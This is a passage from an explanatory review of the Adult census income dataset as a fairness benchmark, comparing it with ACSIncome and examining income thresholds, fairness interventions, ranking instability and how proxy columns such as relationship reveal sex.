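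A classifier can also have high accuracy for a group while missing many of its high earners. On IPUMS Adult, the reconstruction with incomes in dollars, Ding's group trained a different classifier, a gradient boosted decision tree, which adds together many small trees. It identified 58.0% of the White high earners but only 46.5% of the Black high earners. This is an equal opportunity gap of 11.5 points against Black people, but a researcher who compared only accuracy by race could conclude that the classifier favours them.

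### Moving the income threshold

Ding and colleagues used IPUMS Adult to test how much the choice of $50,000 as the income threshold matters. They created datasets with the same people but thresholds from $6,000 to $70,000. For each threshold they trained a gradient boosted decision tree and measured its accuracy and its violations of demographic parity and equal opportunity. They then applied learned fair representations, the reductions method and separate cutoffs to enforce demographic parity, and repeated the measurements. They repeated the experiment for equal opportunity with the last two methods, since the first does not target that criterion.

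Even without an intervention, accuracy and both gaps varied substantially with the income threshold. Achieving either criterion also reduced accuracy more at lower thresholds, with a considerably larger loss near $25,000 than near $50,000. Testing an intervention only on the original Adult can therefore understate the accuracy lost by achieving fairness at a threshold closer to a typical income.

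A rough calculation suggests why. A program that predicts every income correctly can achieve demographic parity only by introducing errors, and it introduces the fewest by changing predictions for the smaller group. In Adult, that group is women, who make up a third of the file. With a threshold of $50,000, the program would have to wrongly predict high incomes for 19% of the women, which would lower its accuracy by about 6 points. If men's and women's incomes follow bell curves of equal width on a logarithmic scale, the shares above $50,000 imply that the gap between the two shares would be about 27 points with a threshold near the median income of $26,000. The same correction would then lower accuracy by about 9 points. Real classifiers lose less accuracy because some of the changed predictions were already wrong, but the pattern should be similar.

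When Ding and colleagues used the reductions method to enforce demographic parity, the violation of equal opportunity grew steadily as the income threshold rose. The reason is probably the same as in the invented example. At higher thresholds, high earners are rarer among women relative to men, so predicting high income at equal rates for both groups creates a larger gap in the share of high earners correctly identified. How well enforcing demographic parity also achieves equal opportunity therefore depends on the income threshold, which most users of Adult did not choose.

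At high income thresholds, the test set had too few high earners to measure equal opportunity precisely. It had 13,755 people, about 4,560 of them women. At $50,000, that gives some 500 high-earning women, enough to estimate the share of them that a model correctly identifies to within about 4 percentage points. If only 3% of women earned more than $70,000, there would be fewer than 140, and the margin would be about 8 points. Ding's group found that this uncertainty made it difficult to compare methods meaningfully.

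### Testing an accounting identity

Adult also serves as a test case for general claims about fairness. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derive an equation that links accuracy to two kinds of unfairness. It applies to scores that are calibrated overall, meaning that among all people with a score of 0.3, for example, 30% really have high incomes. With sex as the protected attribute, the equation is

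imbalance + miscalibration = MSE × [P(woman | Y = 1) − P(woman | Y = 0)]

Imbalance is the difference between the average scores of women and men who have the same true label. Miscalibration is the difference between the shares of women and men with the same score who have high incomes. Both are averages that give more weight to large groups in which the sexes are well mixed. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the score and the true label, which is coded as 1 or 0.

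Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". In Adult, women are about 15% of the people above $50,000 and 39% of the rest, so the bracket is about −0.24. Scoring everyone 0.239 would produce an MSE of 0.18 and a budget of about −0.04. The minus sign means that the unfairness is against women. A more accurate score brings the budget closer to zero. A well-known impossibility result is that imbalance and miscalibration cannot both be zero unless the score is perfect or women and men are equally likely to be high earners.

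The invented example shows how an intervention can move unfairness from one term to the other. Elzayn and Goldin also give a version of the identity for yes-or-no predictions. For the first column of the table, it gives an imbalance of −0.009 and a miscalibration of −0.017, for a total of −0.026. Under demographic parity, the imbalance becomes +0.013 and the miscalibration −0.042, for a total of −0.029. The total is larger in magnitude because accuracy fell. High-income predictions also became much less reliable for women. The share of women predicted to have high incomes who really had them fell from 69% to 49%, while the share for men rose from 78% to 87%.

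To test the identity, Elzayn and Goldin trained four types of classifier on Adult and three other datasets, leaving out the protected attribute and gradually adding other columns. As accuracy improved, the sum of imbalance and miscalibration moved towards zero, close to the predicted line. This agreement shows little more than that the measurements were sound, because the identity follows from algebra and must hold for any calibrated score. Their second experiment, which applied interventions from Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, is more informative. On all four datasets, methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other and to reduce accuracy.

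Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements. This is true of the total in their equation, but the total is a signed sum, so a large unfairness against women can cancel a large unfairness against men. Demographic parity does not appear in the equation, and a researcher who considers the labels themselves unjust may accept a larger budget to achieve it.

### Whether Adult can at least rank methods

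Researchers can reasonably defend using Adult despite many of these problems, because they use it to compare methods rather than to describe American incomes. A benchmark only has to rank methods correctly, so the odd threshold and old data may not matter. Ding and colleagues draw a similar distinction between using census data to study inequality and using it to compare algorithms, and they intend their replacement datasets for comparing algorithms.

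The threshold experiment weakens this defence without refuting it. An intervention could reduce accuracy by twice as much at $25,000 and the order of the methods could still stay the same. But methods can be ranked only if the differences between them are large enough to measure, and the $50,000 threshold makes the differences in accuracy small. In Li's table, six of the eight interventions are within one point of the accuracy of the unmodified classifiers. The three best equal opportunity gaps are 2.8, 3.7 and 4.3 points, measured on test sets that each contained only about 330 high-earning women. Testing every method on the same people makes the comparison more precise than separate samples of that size would, but probably not precise enough to rank those three with confidence.

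A ranking of fairness methods also depends on the income threshold used for tuning. In the threshold experiment, Ding's group tuned learned fair representations at $50,000 and kept those settings for every other threshold. If the method did worse at other thresholds, part of the reason could be that nobody had retuned it. The same applies to any method whose developers adjusted it until it did well on Adult.

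Li and colleagues ran the same eight interventions on other data, which allows a more direct test. When the methods are ranked by the demographic parity gap between the sexes, the rank correlation between Adult and COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, is about −0.1, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. ADV has the second-smallest gap on Adult but the largest on COMPAS, where it increases the gap from 28.4 points to 34.8. Within Adult, the order changes less when the protected attribute is race instead of sex, with a correlation of about 0.6. Changing the criterion from demographic parity to equal opportunity gives a correlation of about −0.4, so methods that do well on one criterion tend to do poorly on the other. With only eight methods, these correlations are imprecise, but they offer little support for the idea that a method that does well on Adult will do well in general.

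Results also depend on the make-up of the test set. Li and colleagues tested methods that ask a large language model to predict a person's income from a written description of their record. Earlier studies reported good results for such methods on test sets with equal numbers of men and women and of high and low earners. When Li's group replaced balanced test sets with random samples from Adult, the average demographic parity gap more than doubled. With GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, the language-model methods averaged 78.5% accuracy and a gap of 15.4 points between the sexes, compared with 83.4% and 10.8 points for the eight conventional interventions. The overall result was the same with newer models, including GPT-5.

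Rankings have also shifted as the methods being compared changed. In 2013, learned fair representations did better than two earlier interventions built on naive Bayes and logistic regression. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) tested eight interventions on Adult and three other datasets, mostly after replacing the training data with artificial records that protect privacy. Learned fair representations still achieved very small gaps but lost a lot of accuracy, while methods that adjust predictions after training gave the most stable compromises. The two findings are compatible because the later study compared different methods and used stronger classifiers. It also used a slightly different version of Adult, with 47,621 people and 10 attributes.

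Theory may determine part of the ranking of fairness methods without a benchmark. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the original scores are the best possible given the available columns, adjusting them afterwards gives the most accurate classifier that satisfies their fairness criteria. Agarwal's group found cases in which this kind of adjustment, which uses separate cutoffs for each group, produced more errors than their own method. This can happen when the original scores are not the best possible. Ding's group conjecture that well-tuned tree classifiers come so close to the best possible scores on their newer census datasets that no method will beat separate cutoffs there. If the same is true of Adult, a new method may appear to do better on it only because it was compared with a poorly tuned classifier.

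## Whether the findings hold on newer census data

### ACSIncome and folktables

Ding and colleagues built ACSIncome, their replacement for Adult, from the American Community Survey (ACS). The Census Bureau sends this survey to about 3.5 million US households a year, and federal law requires them to answer. The CPS, Adult's source, is voluntary and covers about 60,000 households. The task is still to predict whether a person's income is above $50,000, but the label is based on total personal income instead of adjusted gross income. The conditions for including a record are nearly the same as Adult's: age over 16, income over $100, at least one hour of work in a usual week and a survey weight of at least 1.

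ACSIncome has ten features: age, class of worker, education, marital status, occupation, place of birth, relationship, usual weekly hours, sex and race. It leaves out Adult's capital gains and losses, survey weight and duplicate education column. Its relationship column has a single code for "Husband/wife", so unlike Adult's, it does not directly reveal a married person's sex.

For 2018, the published paper gives 1,599,229 records, about 33 times as many as Adult. A revised version gives 1,664,500 in one table and the original number in another, so researchers should report how many rows they used. Even one state can provide a large dataset. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) uses only California's 2018 records, which cover 195,665 people.

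Ding's group also released folktables, a free Python package that downloads the census files and builds the dataset for a chosen state and year. It covers the fifty states and Puerto Rico from 2014 to 2018, which makes 255 datasets for each task. Users can change the income threshold or define new tasks. Besides the income task, the group defined four for predicting whether someone has public health insurance, has stayed at the same address for a year, has a job, or commutes for more than 20 minutes.

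ACSIncome keeps Adult's $50,000 threshold, which now marks a lower real income. US consumer prices rose by about 70% between 1994 and 2018, so $50,000 in 2018 bought roughly what $29,500 had bought in 1994, when the median income was $26,000. About 37% of the people in ACSIncome are above the threshold, compared with 24% in Adult, and accuracy is lower as a result. Predicting a low income for everybody is right 63.1% of the time on ACSIncome, and logistic regression reaches 77.1%, compared with 85% on Adult. On both datasets, logistic regression removes slightly more than a third of the errors made by predicting a low income for everybody, so the lower accuracy doesn't mean that the newer columns are less informative.

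### Differences between states and years

Ding and colleagues tested whether interventions work equally well in every state. They trained a gradient boosted decision tree in each state, measured the demographic parity gap between White and Black people, and then applied the same three interventions as in their threshold experiment. Learned fair representations reduced the gap by 10 percentage points in some states and by almost nothing in others, including Hawaii. Separate cutoffs lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point in some states and by nearly 5 in others.

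Some of this variation probably reflects the size of the smaller group in each state, since changing that group's predictions usually reduces overall accuracy the least. In Maine, where Black people are less than 2% of the population, changing the predictions for a fifth of them would alter overall accuracy by less than half a point. In Mississippi, where they are more than a third, the same change could lower accuracy by several points.

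Ding's group also trained classifiers in California, Texas, Indiana and New York and tested each one in the other 49 states. Accuracy and the demographic parity gap both varied widely, and a classifier that satisfied demographic parity in its home state could violate it elsewhere. For example, suppose a classifier achieves demographic parity in one state by using a cutoff of 0.5 for White people and 0.4 for Black people, with 30% of each group scoring above its cutoff. If 40% of White people and 25% of Black people in another state score above the same cutoffs, the gap there is 15 percentage points.

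Another experiment compared a single national classifier with the combined results of separate classifiers for each state. The gaps in the table are White minus Black.

| Intervention | National accuracy | National gap | State-by-state accuracy | State-by-state gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| Learned fair representations | 78.7% | 16.6 | 79.4% | 14.0 |
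| Separate cutoffs | 79.2% | 0.3 | 80.2% | −0.6 |

Working state by state improved accuracy by about one point even without an intervention, probably because ACSIncome has no column for where a person lives and training by state supplies that information. The small reversed gap in the last row can arise even when rates are equal within every state, because Black and White people are distributed differently across states with high and low incomes.

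On the newer national data, learned fair representations lowered accuracy by 3 points and narrowed the gap by only 1.1 points, although the same method had almost eliminated disparity on Adult in 2013. Ding and colleagues took the method's settings from an AI Fairness 360 tutorial on Adult, so the result shows that settings chosen for Adult can fail on newer data, but not how well the method could do with better settings.

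Results were steadier over time than between states. The group trained classifiers on national data from 2014 and tested them on data from each year through 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the demographic parity gap stayed essentially constant, with or without an intervention. Equal opportunity gaps were also stable. Accuracy may have fallen partly because rising wages lifted more people over the fixed $50,000 threshold each year. Stability over such a short period does not imply that results from 1994 data still hold.

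### Comparing disparities in 1994 and 2018

Ding and colleagues made one direct comparison of the old and new data. The equal opportunity gap between White and Black people was 11.5 points on IPUMS Adult and 14.8 points on ACSIncome, where the classifier identified 66.5% of White high earners and 51.7% of Black high earners. They conclude that neither more data nor 24 years of social change automatically reduces such disparities.

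They attribute this to a difference between income prediction and tasks such as face recognition, where a clear photograph usually contains the answer and better training data can bring errors close to zero for everyone. Age, education and occupation do not determine a person's income, so even the best possible classifier makes many errors, and the question is which people it misclassifies.

The comparison supports the claim that the gap persisted, but not that it grew. If the test set was the same as in the threshold experiment, it contained only about 160 Black high earners from 1994. The margin of error on the 11.5-point gap would then be about 8 points, so 14.8 is well within range. The two thresholds also fall at different places in the income distribution, which affects the size of the gap.

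The gap between men and women seems to have changed more. In *Privacy Cost as Equity Input*, Naidu (2026) trained small neural networks on Adult and on 50,000 people from ACSIncome in California, Texas and New York. The demographic parity gap by sex was 18.4 to 18.8 points on Adult and 7.9 to 9.7 on ACSIncome, depending on how much noise Naidu added during training to protect privacy. The samples were about the same size, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference. Changes in women's earnings since 1994 could explain it, and so could the choice of three states.

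One of Naidu's main findings also did not replicate on ACSIncome. The study proposes a ratio that compares how often a group receives high-income predictions with how far the classifier overfits that group, meaning how much more accurate it is on its training data than on new people. Overfitting can help an attacker work out whose records were in the training data. On Adult, men had a clearly higher ratio than women at moderate and weak levels of privacy protection. On ACSIncome, the uncertainty intervals included zero at every level. The classifiers barely overfitted ACSIncome, which makes the ratio very noisy, so the effect could be absent or hidden by the noise.

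### Whether any method beats separate cutoffs

Ding and colleagues conjecture that no method will beat separate cutoffs on their datasets if the underlying classifier is well tuned, whether the goal is demographic parity or equal error rates. Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested the part about error rates in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They argue that earlier comparisons had two faults. First, researchers usually made separate cutoffs satisfy equalized odds exactly but allowed other methods some remaining disparity, which makes it easier to stay accurate. Second, they compared methods built on classifiers of different quality, so a new method could win because its classifier was better. The first fault might explain why separate cutoffs sometimes produced more errors than the reductions method in the 2018 experiments on Adult.

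To correct the first fault, Cruz and Hardt allowed every method the same violation r of equalized odds:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | S = a, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = b, Y = y)| ≤ r

This must hold for every pair of groups a and b, among both high earners (y = 1) and low earners (y = 0). With r = 0.05, for example, the share of high earners correctly identified and the share of low earners wrongly predicted to have high incomes can each differ between groups by at most 5 percentage points.

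They corrected the second fault with a step that they call unprocessing. It takes any classifier, including one trained to be fair, and chooses the cutoff for each group that gives the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. This reveals how good the underlying scores are. The full procedure for each dataset was as follows:

1. Train 1,000 classifiers, using 20 combinations of ordinary and fairness methods with 50 random settings each.
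2. Unprocess all of them and select the one with the highest accuracy.
3. Adjust the selected classifier's cutoffs to meet each level of r, in steps of 0.01.
4. Compare the results with all 1,000 original classifiers on new data.

The experiments compared a total of 11,000 classifiers on the five ACS tasks and a survey of medical spending, with race as the protected attribute. In every case, the most accurate classifier, once its cutoffs were adjusted, matched or beat all the others at every level of r, within statistical uncertainty. On ACSIncome, the most accurate classifier was an ordinary gradient boosted decision tree. On three of the other ACS tasks, it had been trained with a fairness method, which apparently helped by making its scores more accurate. Learned fair representations could achieve low disparity, but only with a large loss of accuracy, even after a search for good settings.

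This is strong evidence for the conjecture as it applies to equalized odds. The test does not cover demographic parity, and it includes only five fairness methods, chosen partly because usable code existed. Some users also cannot apply separate cutoffs, because they do not know people's sex or race or are not allowed to take it into account. Hardt co-wrote the original method, the conjecture and the test, so replication by an unconnected group would be valuable. Cruz and Hardt have published their code and detailed results.

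Separate cutoffs can still fail in ordinary use. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applied Fairlearn's version of the method in eight evaluations, one of them on ACS data instead of Adult. The method reduced the disparity in 9 of 14 cases where the demographic parity gap was initially over 20 points, but increased it in 3 of 4 cases where the gap was initially under 5. All five failures among the large gaps reversed when Narla either set a minimum group size or fitted the cutoffs on data that the classifier had not been trained on. Cruz and Hardt had fitted their cutoffs on separate data from the start. Narla did not compare the method with other interventions, so these failures do not contradict the conjecture.

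### A recent method on both kinds of data

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, August 2026) allows a broader comparison between ACS data and older benchmarks. It uses neural networks trained on a huge number of artificial tables. Such a network can make predictions for a new table without further training, using some labelled rows as examples. The paper's version, FairTFM, treats a random column of each artificial table as the protected attribute. It learns to predict the label while hiding the protected attribute from a second predictor, much as ADV does. A weight controls how much this hiding counts during training.

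FairTFM was tested on 120 ACS tasks, one for each combination of the five prediction problems, three protected attributes and eight states. It was then tested on 12 tasks from six other datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Law School, a set of hospital records and a set of labelled celebrity photographs. The table shows average accuracy and demographic parity gaps. TabPFNv2.5 is a similar network with no fairness intervention, and FairPFN is an earlier one trained for a causal definition of fairness.

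| Model | Accuracy, ACS | Gap, ACS | Accuracy, older data | Gap, older data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5 | 77.0% | 12.1 points | 79.3% | 9.7 points |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 10.7 | 78.4% | 9.9 |
| FairPFN | 69.0% | 4.3 | 73.7% | 4.5 |
| FairTFM, weight 0.7 | 72.9% | 7.7 | 75.2% | 4.9 |
| FairTFM, weight 25 | 68.8% | 5.9 | 70.8% | 1.1 |

The main pattern was the same on the ACS tasks and the older data. The most accurate networks had some of the largest gaps, and increasing FairTFM's weight reduced both the gap and accuracy. But some comparisons between models differed. With the lower weight, FairTFM was as accurate as logistic regression on the ACS tasks but 3 points less accurate on the older data. FairPFN had the smallest gap on the ACS tasks, while FairTFM with the higher weight had the smallest on the older data.

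Adult accounts for only three of the 12 older tasks, and Kenfack and colleagues report only the average of all 12. The agreement therefore suggests that the trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity is general, but it does not show that Adult alone would have produced the same result.

### The debate over retiring Adult

The case for dropping Adult is that ACSIncome is now available and better suited to the same task. It is larger and more recent, has clearer documentation and an adjustable income threshold, and lets researchers check whether a result holds in more than one place. A method that succeeds only on Adult may depend on the 1994 threshold or on settings that earlier researchers tuned to the same 48,842 people. Cruz and Hardt describe ACSIncome as a larger, modern version of Adult and use it instead.

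Many researchers still use Adult rather than the newer data. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), a review of research on fairness in software, found Adult in 48 studies, more than any other dataset, with German Credit second at 37. In 2026, Li and colleagues compared eight interventions on only three datasets, Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset, which they chose as well-established benchmarks.

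There are better reasons to keep using Adult than familiarity. It allows comparison with older methods, and it is small enough for experiments that require thousands of training runs. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026), which divides the people in Adult into three classes by income and education, adds that few real datasets suit research on predictions with more than two outcomes. That shortage is a less persuasive reason now that ACSIncome and IPUMS Adult provide incomes in dollars, which researchers can divide into as many bands as they like.

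Some studies compromise by using Adult alongside other data. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025), a study of how anonymising data affects fairness, uses IPUMS Adult, ACSIncome and COMPAS. It sets the income threshold at the median by default and then varies it. Angelozzi and Arcolezi also include Adult and ACSIncome in their benchmark, and set the ACSIncome threshold at the median of about $38,000.

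The evidence for using many datasets is stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement for Adult. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) tested seven interventions on 44 datasets. With different choices of protected attribute, this gave 136 scenarios and 5,440 trained models. The ranking of the interventions varied considerably between scenarios, and none was consistently best. Many changed the results by no more than one point. Every intervention's effect on equalized odds depended partly on how well the other columns predicted the protected attribute. The study did not use unprocessing, so some of the instability may come from differences in the underlying classifiers. Even so, the results give little reason to trust a ranking from one dataset, whether Adult or ACSIncome.

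Adult is therefore still useful as one test among several, preferably in the IPUMS version with more than one income threshold. Despite its title, "Retiring Adult" asks for little more than this. Ding and colleagues hope "at the very least" to reduce overreliance on the dataset.

### What the newer data do not repair

ACSIncome still uses survey data only from Americans, which Ding and colleagues call an obvious limitation. Using a wider collection of datasets helps only partly, because nearly 60% of those Simson and colleagues gathered also come from the United States. ACSIncome's prediction task is as contrived as Adult's, people still report their own incomes, and the filters still exclude anyone without paid work.

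The newer data also leave the causal questions open. Ding's group suggest that their datasets would be interesting test cases for causal inference but say they "haven't yet explored" this use. A researcher with 1.6 million records can estimate the association between sex and income very precisely, but the additional records do not show how much of that association runs through occupation, hours or marriage, or whether employers would have paid the same person differently had their sex been different.

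## Why deleting the sex column does not remove sex

### What the relationship column reveals

Two of the six values in Adult's relationship column, Husband and Wife, are sex-specific terms. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024), a study of algorithms under European discrimination law, counts the men and women with each value.

| Relationship | Women | Men | Share who are women |
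|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | 1 | 19,715 | 0.0% |
| Wife | 2,328 | 3 | 99.9% |
| Unmarried | 3,928 | 1,197 | 76.6% |
| Not-in-family | 5,870 | 6,713 | 46.7% |
| Other-relative | 689 | 817 | 45.8% |
| Own-child | 3,376 | 4,205 | 44.5% |
| Total | 16,192 | 32,650 | 33.2% |

The relationship column labels 45% of the people in the file as husbands or wives, and inferring sex from those labels gives the wrong answer for only four of them. Those four are probably recording errors, since no US state recognised same-sex marriage in 1994. The column is much less informative about the sex of everyone else.

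The best rule based on the relationship column alone predicts "female" for Wife and Unmarried and "male" for the other four values. It is correct for 37,706 people, or 77.2%, compared with 66.8% for predicting "male" every time. The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on the two-to-one ratio of men to women. It is the probability that a rule assigns a randomly chosen woman a higher likelihood of being female than it assigns a randomly chosen man, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect rule gives 1. Based on the counts in the table, the relationship column has an AUC of 0.86.

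A classifier can still predict sex from the remaining columns. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023), Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues trained three types of classifier to predict sex from the rest of the record, including relationship but not marital status. All three had an AUC of about 0.94 and an accuracy of about 85%.

Merging Husband and Wife into a single value, "Spouse", would not be enough to remove sex from Adult, although *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) calls removing the gendered labels the ideal solution. Most wives are missing from the file, so 89% of the people with either label are men. With the labels merged, the best rule would still guess sex correctly for 72.4% of people, with an AUC of 0.76.

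A merged column could still produce a large disparity in predicted income. Suppose a program predicts a high income for 40% of spouses, chosen without regard to sex, and for nobody else. It would predict high incomes for 24% of the men and 6% of the women, a gap of 18 points. Li and colleagues measured about the same gap for ordinary classifiers on Adult.

### Marital status, occupation and hours

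Weerts and colleagues measured how much each categorical column reveals about sex using mutual information, which is how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. They describe the scale as running from 0 to 1, but their score for the "relationship" column matches the counts above only when calculated with natural logarithms, which give a maximum of 0.635 for sex in Adult. The last column of the table shows their scores divided by this maximum.

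| Column | Mutual information with sex | Share of the uncertainty about sex removed |
|---|---|---|
| relationship | 0.271 | 43% |
| marital-status | 0.112 | 18% |
| occupation | 0.099 | 16% |
| workclass | 0.013 | 2% |
| education | 0.005 | 1% |
| native-country | 0.002 | under 1% |

The percentages cannot be added together because the columns overlap, and marital status in particular repeats much of what relationship records.

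The table leaves out numerical columns such as hours of work. In the Bayesian network that Le Quy and colleagues fitted to Adult, hours depend directly on sex. They report that about seven times as many men as women work more than 40 hours a week. Since the file has two men for every woman, a man is about three and a half times as likely as a woman to work more than 40 hours.

The network also connects sex directly to education, although education removes only 1% of the uncertainty about sex. In a dataset this large, even a weak dependence can produce an arrow. Strong dependences can also be missing from the network, because Le Quy and colleagues simplified the columns before fitting it. They grouped occupations into three broad categories and reduced relationship to "married" and "other", which erased the difference between husbands and wives.

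An average over a whole column can hide a single revealing value. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) therefore tests each value separately, measuring how much it multiplies the odds that a person belongs to a group. With a threshold of 19, the test flags Husband, Wife and one occupation, private household service, in which 94% of the 242 workers are women. It does not flag "married with a civilian spouse", although 89% of those people are men, because this value raises the odds of being male only fourfold, from about 2 to 1 in Adult as a whole to 8 to 1.

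The value that passed the test applies to 22,379 people, so it probably matters more for predicting income than the occupation that failed. Sharma leaves the choice of threshold to the organisation using the test. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

### How weak clues combine

Several columns can reveal sex together even if none does so alone. If the columns are independent among women and also among men, the odds multiply:

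odds(female, given all the values) = odds(female) × B₁ × B₂ × … × Bₖ

Each B is the share of women with a given value divided by the share of men with it. Suppose a person has five values that are each twice as common among women as among men. The starting odds in Adult are about 1 to 2, so any one of these values would raise the probability that the person is a woman from 33% to 50%. All five together would raise the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. Each value would pass Sharma's test because its B of 2 is far below 19, but the five Bs multiply to 32. Sharma acknowledges that the test does not cover such combinations.

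Real columns carry overlapping information, so the true gain is smaller than the formula suggests. Cornacchia and colleagues measured it on a reduced version of Adult. They deleted sex, age, race and marital status, along with every column whose correlation with any of these exceeded 0.35. This left six columns: education, occupation, type of employer, capital gains, capital losses and hours of work. The best classifier still predicted sex with an AUC of 0.80 and an accuracy of 75%, not far below what the relationship column achieves alone. Occupation remained even though knowing it removes 16% of the uncertainty about sex, so whether a column counts as a weak proxy depends on the measure.

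A classifier trained to predict income learns which combinations of values are common among high earners, without needing to infer anyone's sex. About 85% of Adult's high earners are men. A decision tree might put married people who work long hours in skilled trades into one branch. Most people in that branch will be men, and all of them will get the same prediction, as if the tree had used sex.

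Other attributes can also have proxies in the remaining columns. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes a tree trained on Adult in which a combination of age, sex and capital losses served as a proxy for marital status.

### What happens when columns are deleted

Leaving protected attributes out of a model is called fairness through unawareness. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes this approach as generally insufficient because other features can act as proxies for the missing attributes. Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree on Adult without the sex column and found that its first and most influential split used the relationship column.

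They also tried to repair the tree. For each part, they measured its association with sex and its influence on predictions, meaning how often the prediction changes when that part receives another person's data. They then replaced parts with constants until no part exceeded their limits on both measures. The repaired tree still split first on relationship, but a constant had replaced a split on education further down, which made the first split much less influential. Such repairs generally reduce accuracy somewhat.

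Cornacchia and colleagues removed the relationship column and other strong proxies as well as the sex column. The table shows their results averaged over seven ordinary income classifiers.

| Columns left out | Accuracy on income | Equal opportunity gap | Best AUC for recovering sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 84.6% | 5.3 points | 0.94 |
| All but six weakly correlated columns | 80.9% | 4.7 points | 0.80 |

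Deleting the additional columns lowered accuracy for every classifier. The equal opportunity gap shrank for four of them and grew for three. The test set contained only about 170 high-earning women, so each gap has a margin of error of roughly 7 points. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the deletions helped.

In the same study, the researchers took each person with a low-income prediction and generated 100 altered records that would receive a high-income prediction. A separate classifier then predicted the sex of the person in each altered record. With ordinary classifiers and the fuller set of columns, the predicted sex changed to male for women 67 to 79 percentage points more often than it changed to female for men. The altered records that gave women a high-income prediction therefore tended to look like men's records.

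This pattern confirms that the income classifiers depend on columns related to sex, but it is weaker evidence that they are unfair. Most high earners in Adult are men, so an altered record that resembles a high earner's will usually resemble a man's, even if the income classifier is perfectly accurate.

More recent work has automated the deletion of proxies. In *Talking Trees* (2025), a language model builds decision trees and can follow instructions to make them fairer. In its reasoning on Adult, the model proposes dropping relationship and marital status, then occupation, then hours, and predicts some loss of accuracy. It also proposes raising the predicted probabilities in branches that contain mostly women, without giving the tree the sex column. That step would use proxies to reduce the disparity, so deleting them all would make it impossible.

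### Hiding sex in a learned representation

Instead of deleting columns, researchers can transform them into new numbers that predict income but contain as little information as possible about sex. Learned fair representations are an early example. A demanding test is to train a second model, called a probe, to predict sex from the new numbers.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues ran this test on Adult and six other prediction tasks in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026). They compared ordinary training with two ways of hiding sex. The first makes the new numbers follow nearly the same distribution for men and women overall. The second does so separately among high and low earners. They then trained five probes and reported the most successful one.

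| Training on Adult | AUC for income | AUC for recovering sex | Same, within an income class | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 40 points | 28 points |
| Sex hidden overall | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 4 | 40 |
| Sex hidden within each income class | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 17 | 8 |

These gaps are not comparable with those from other studies of Adult because Parikh and colleagues removed half of the high-earning women to create a harder case. This left about 6% of women earning above $50,000, compared with 30% of men. The gaps are averages of three training runs.

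Hiding sex overall almost achieved demographic parity, but it made income predictions much worse and increased the equalized odds gap. The fourth column helps explain why. High earners are much rarer among women in this sample, so the distributions for men and women can match only if some low-earning women receive numbers typical of high-earning men, or the reverse. Men and women in the same income class then have different numbers, so a probe that compares people within that class can still tell them apart.

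Hiding sex within each income class avoids this problem, but the overall AUC for recovering sex remains at 0.62, about what the income label alone would give. If 30% of men and 6% of women have high incomes, predicting sex from income class alone gives an AUC of 0.5 + (0.30 − 0.06) / 2 = 0.62. In the unmodified Adult dataset, the same calculation gives about 0.60. An accurate income prediction is therefore a proxy for sex, and no method can hide sex completely while predicting income perfectly.

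Parikh and colleagues conclude that removing all information about a protected attribute is neither desirable nor sufficient for fairness. The results support this for anyone who wants equalized odds. Someone who wants demographic parity may see the second row as a success, since the gap fell from 40 points to 4, and accept the lower accuracy. But the parity may not hold when the data change. In another experiment, the researchers hid group membership using data in which both groups had equal shares of positive labels, then tested the model on data with very unequal shares. The demographic parity gap rose from 2 points to 19.

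### What is lost along with the proxies

Most proxies for sex also predict income for other reasons. Among both men and women, someone who works 60 hours a week will usually earn more than someone in the same job who works 20. Deleting the hours column removes information about sex, but it also removes information that helps predict income within each sex.

Deleting hours and occupation as well can make predictions less accurate for women. Suppose that 20 of 100 women work long hours in professional jobs and that 12 of those 20 earn more than $50,000, while none of the other 80 do. A classifier that uses hours and occupation can predict high incomes for the 20 and so identify all 12 high earners. Without those columns, it may give every woman a 12% chance of a high income and therefore predict a low income for all 100.

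Le Quy and colleagues warn that removing every correlated column might drastically reduce a dataset's usefulness. Cornacchia and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the loss. When they cut the fuller set of columns to six, the classifiers lost about 40% of their improvement over predicting a low income for everybody. Some of this loss has little to do with sex, because the researchers also deleted age, an important predictor of income.

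Information about sex can sometimes be separated from information that predicts income, as in the relationship column. Being married is a strong predictor of high income in Adult, but married men and women have high incomes at almost the same rate, so distinguishing "Husband" from "Wife" adds very little to the prediction. Merging the two labels should therefore barely change a model's predictions, which keeps accuracy almost the same but also leaves most of the disparity between men and women in place.

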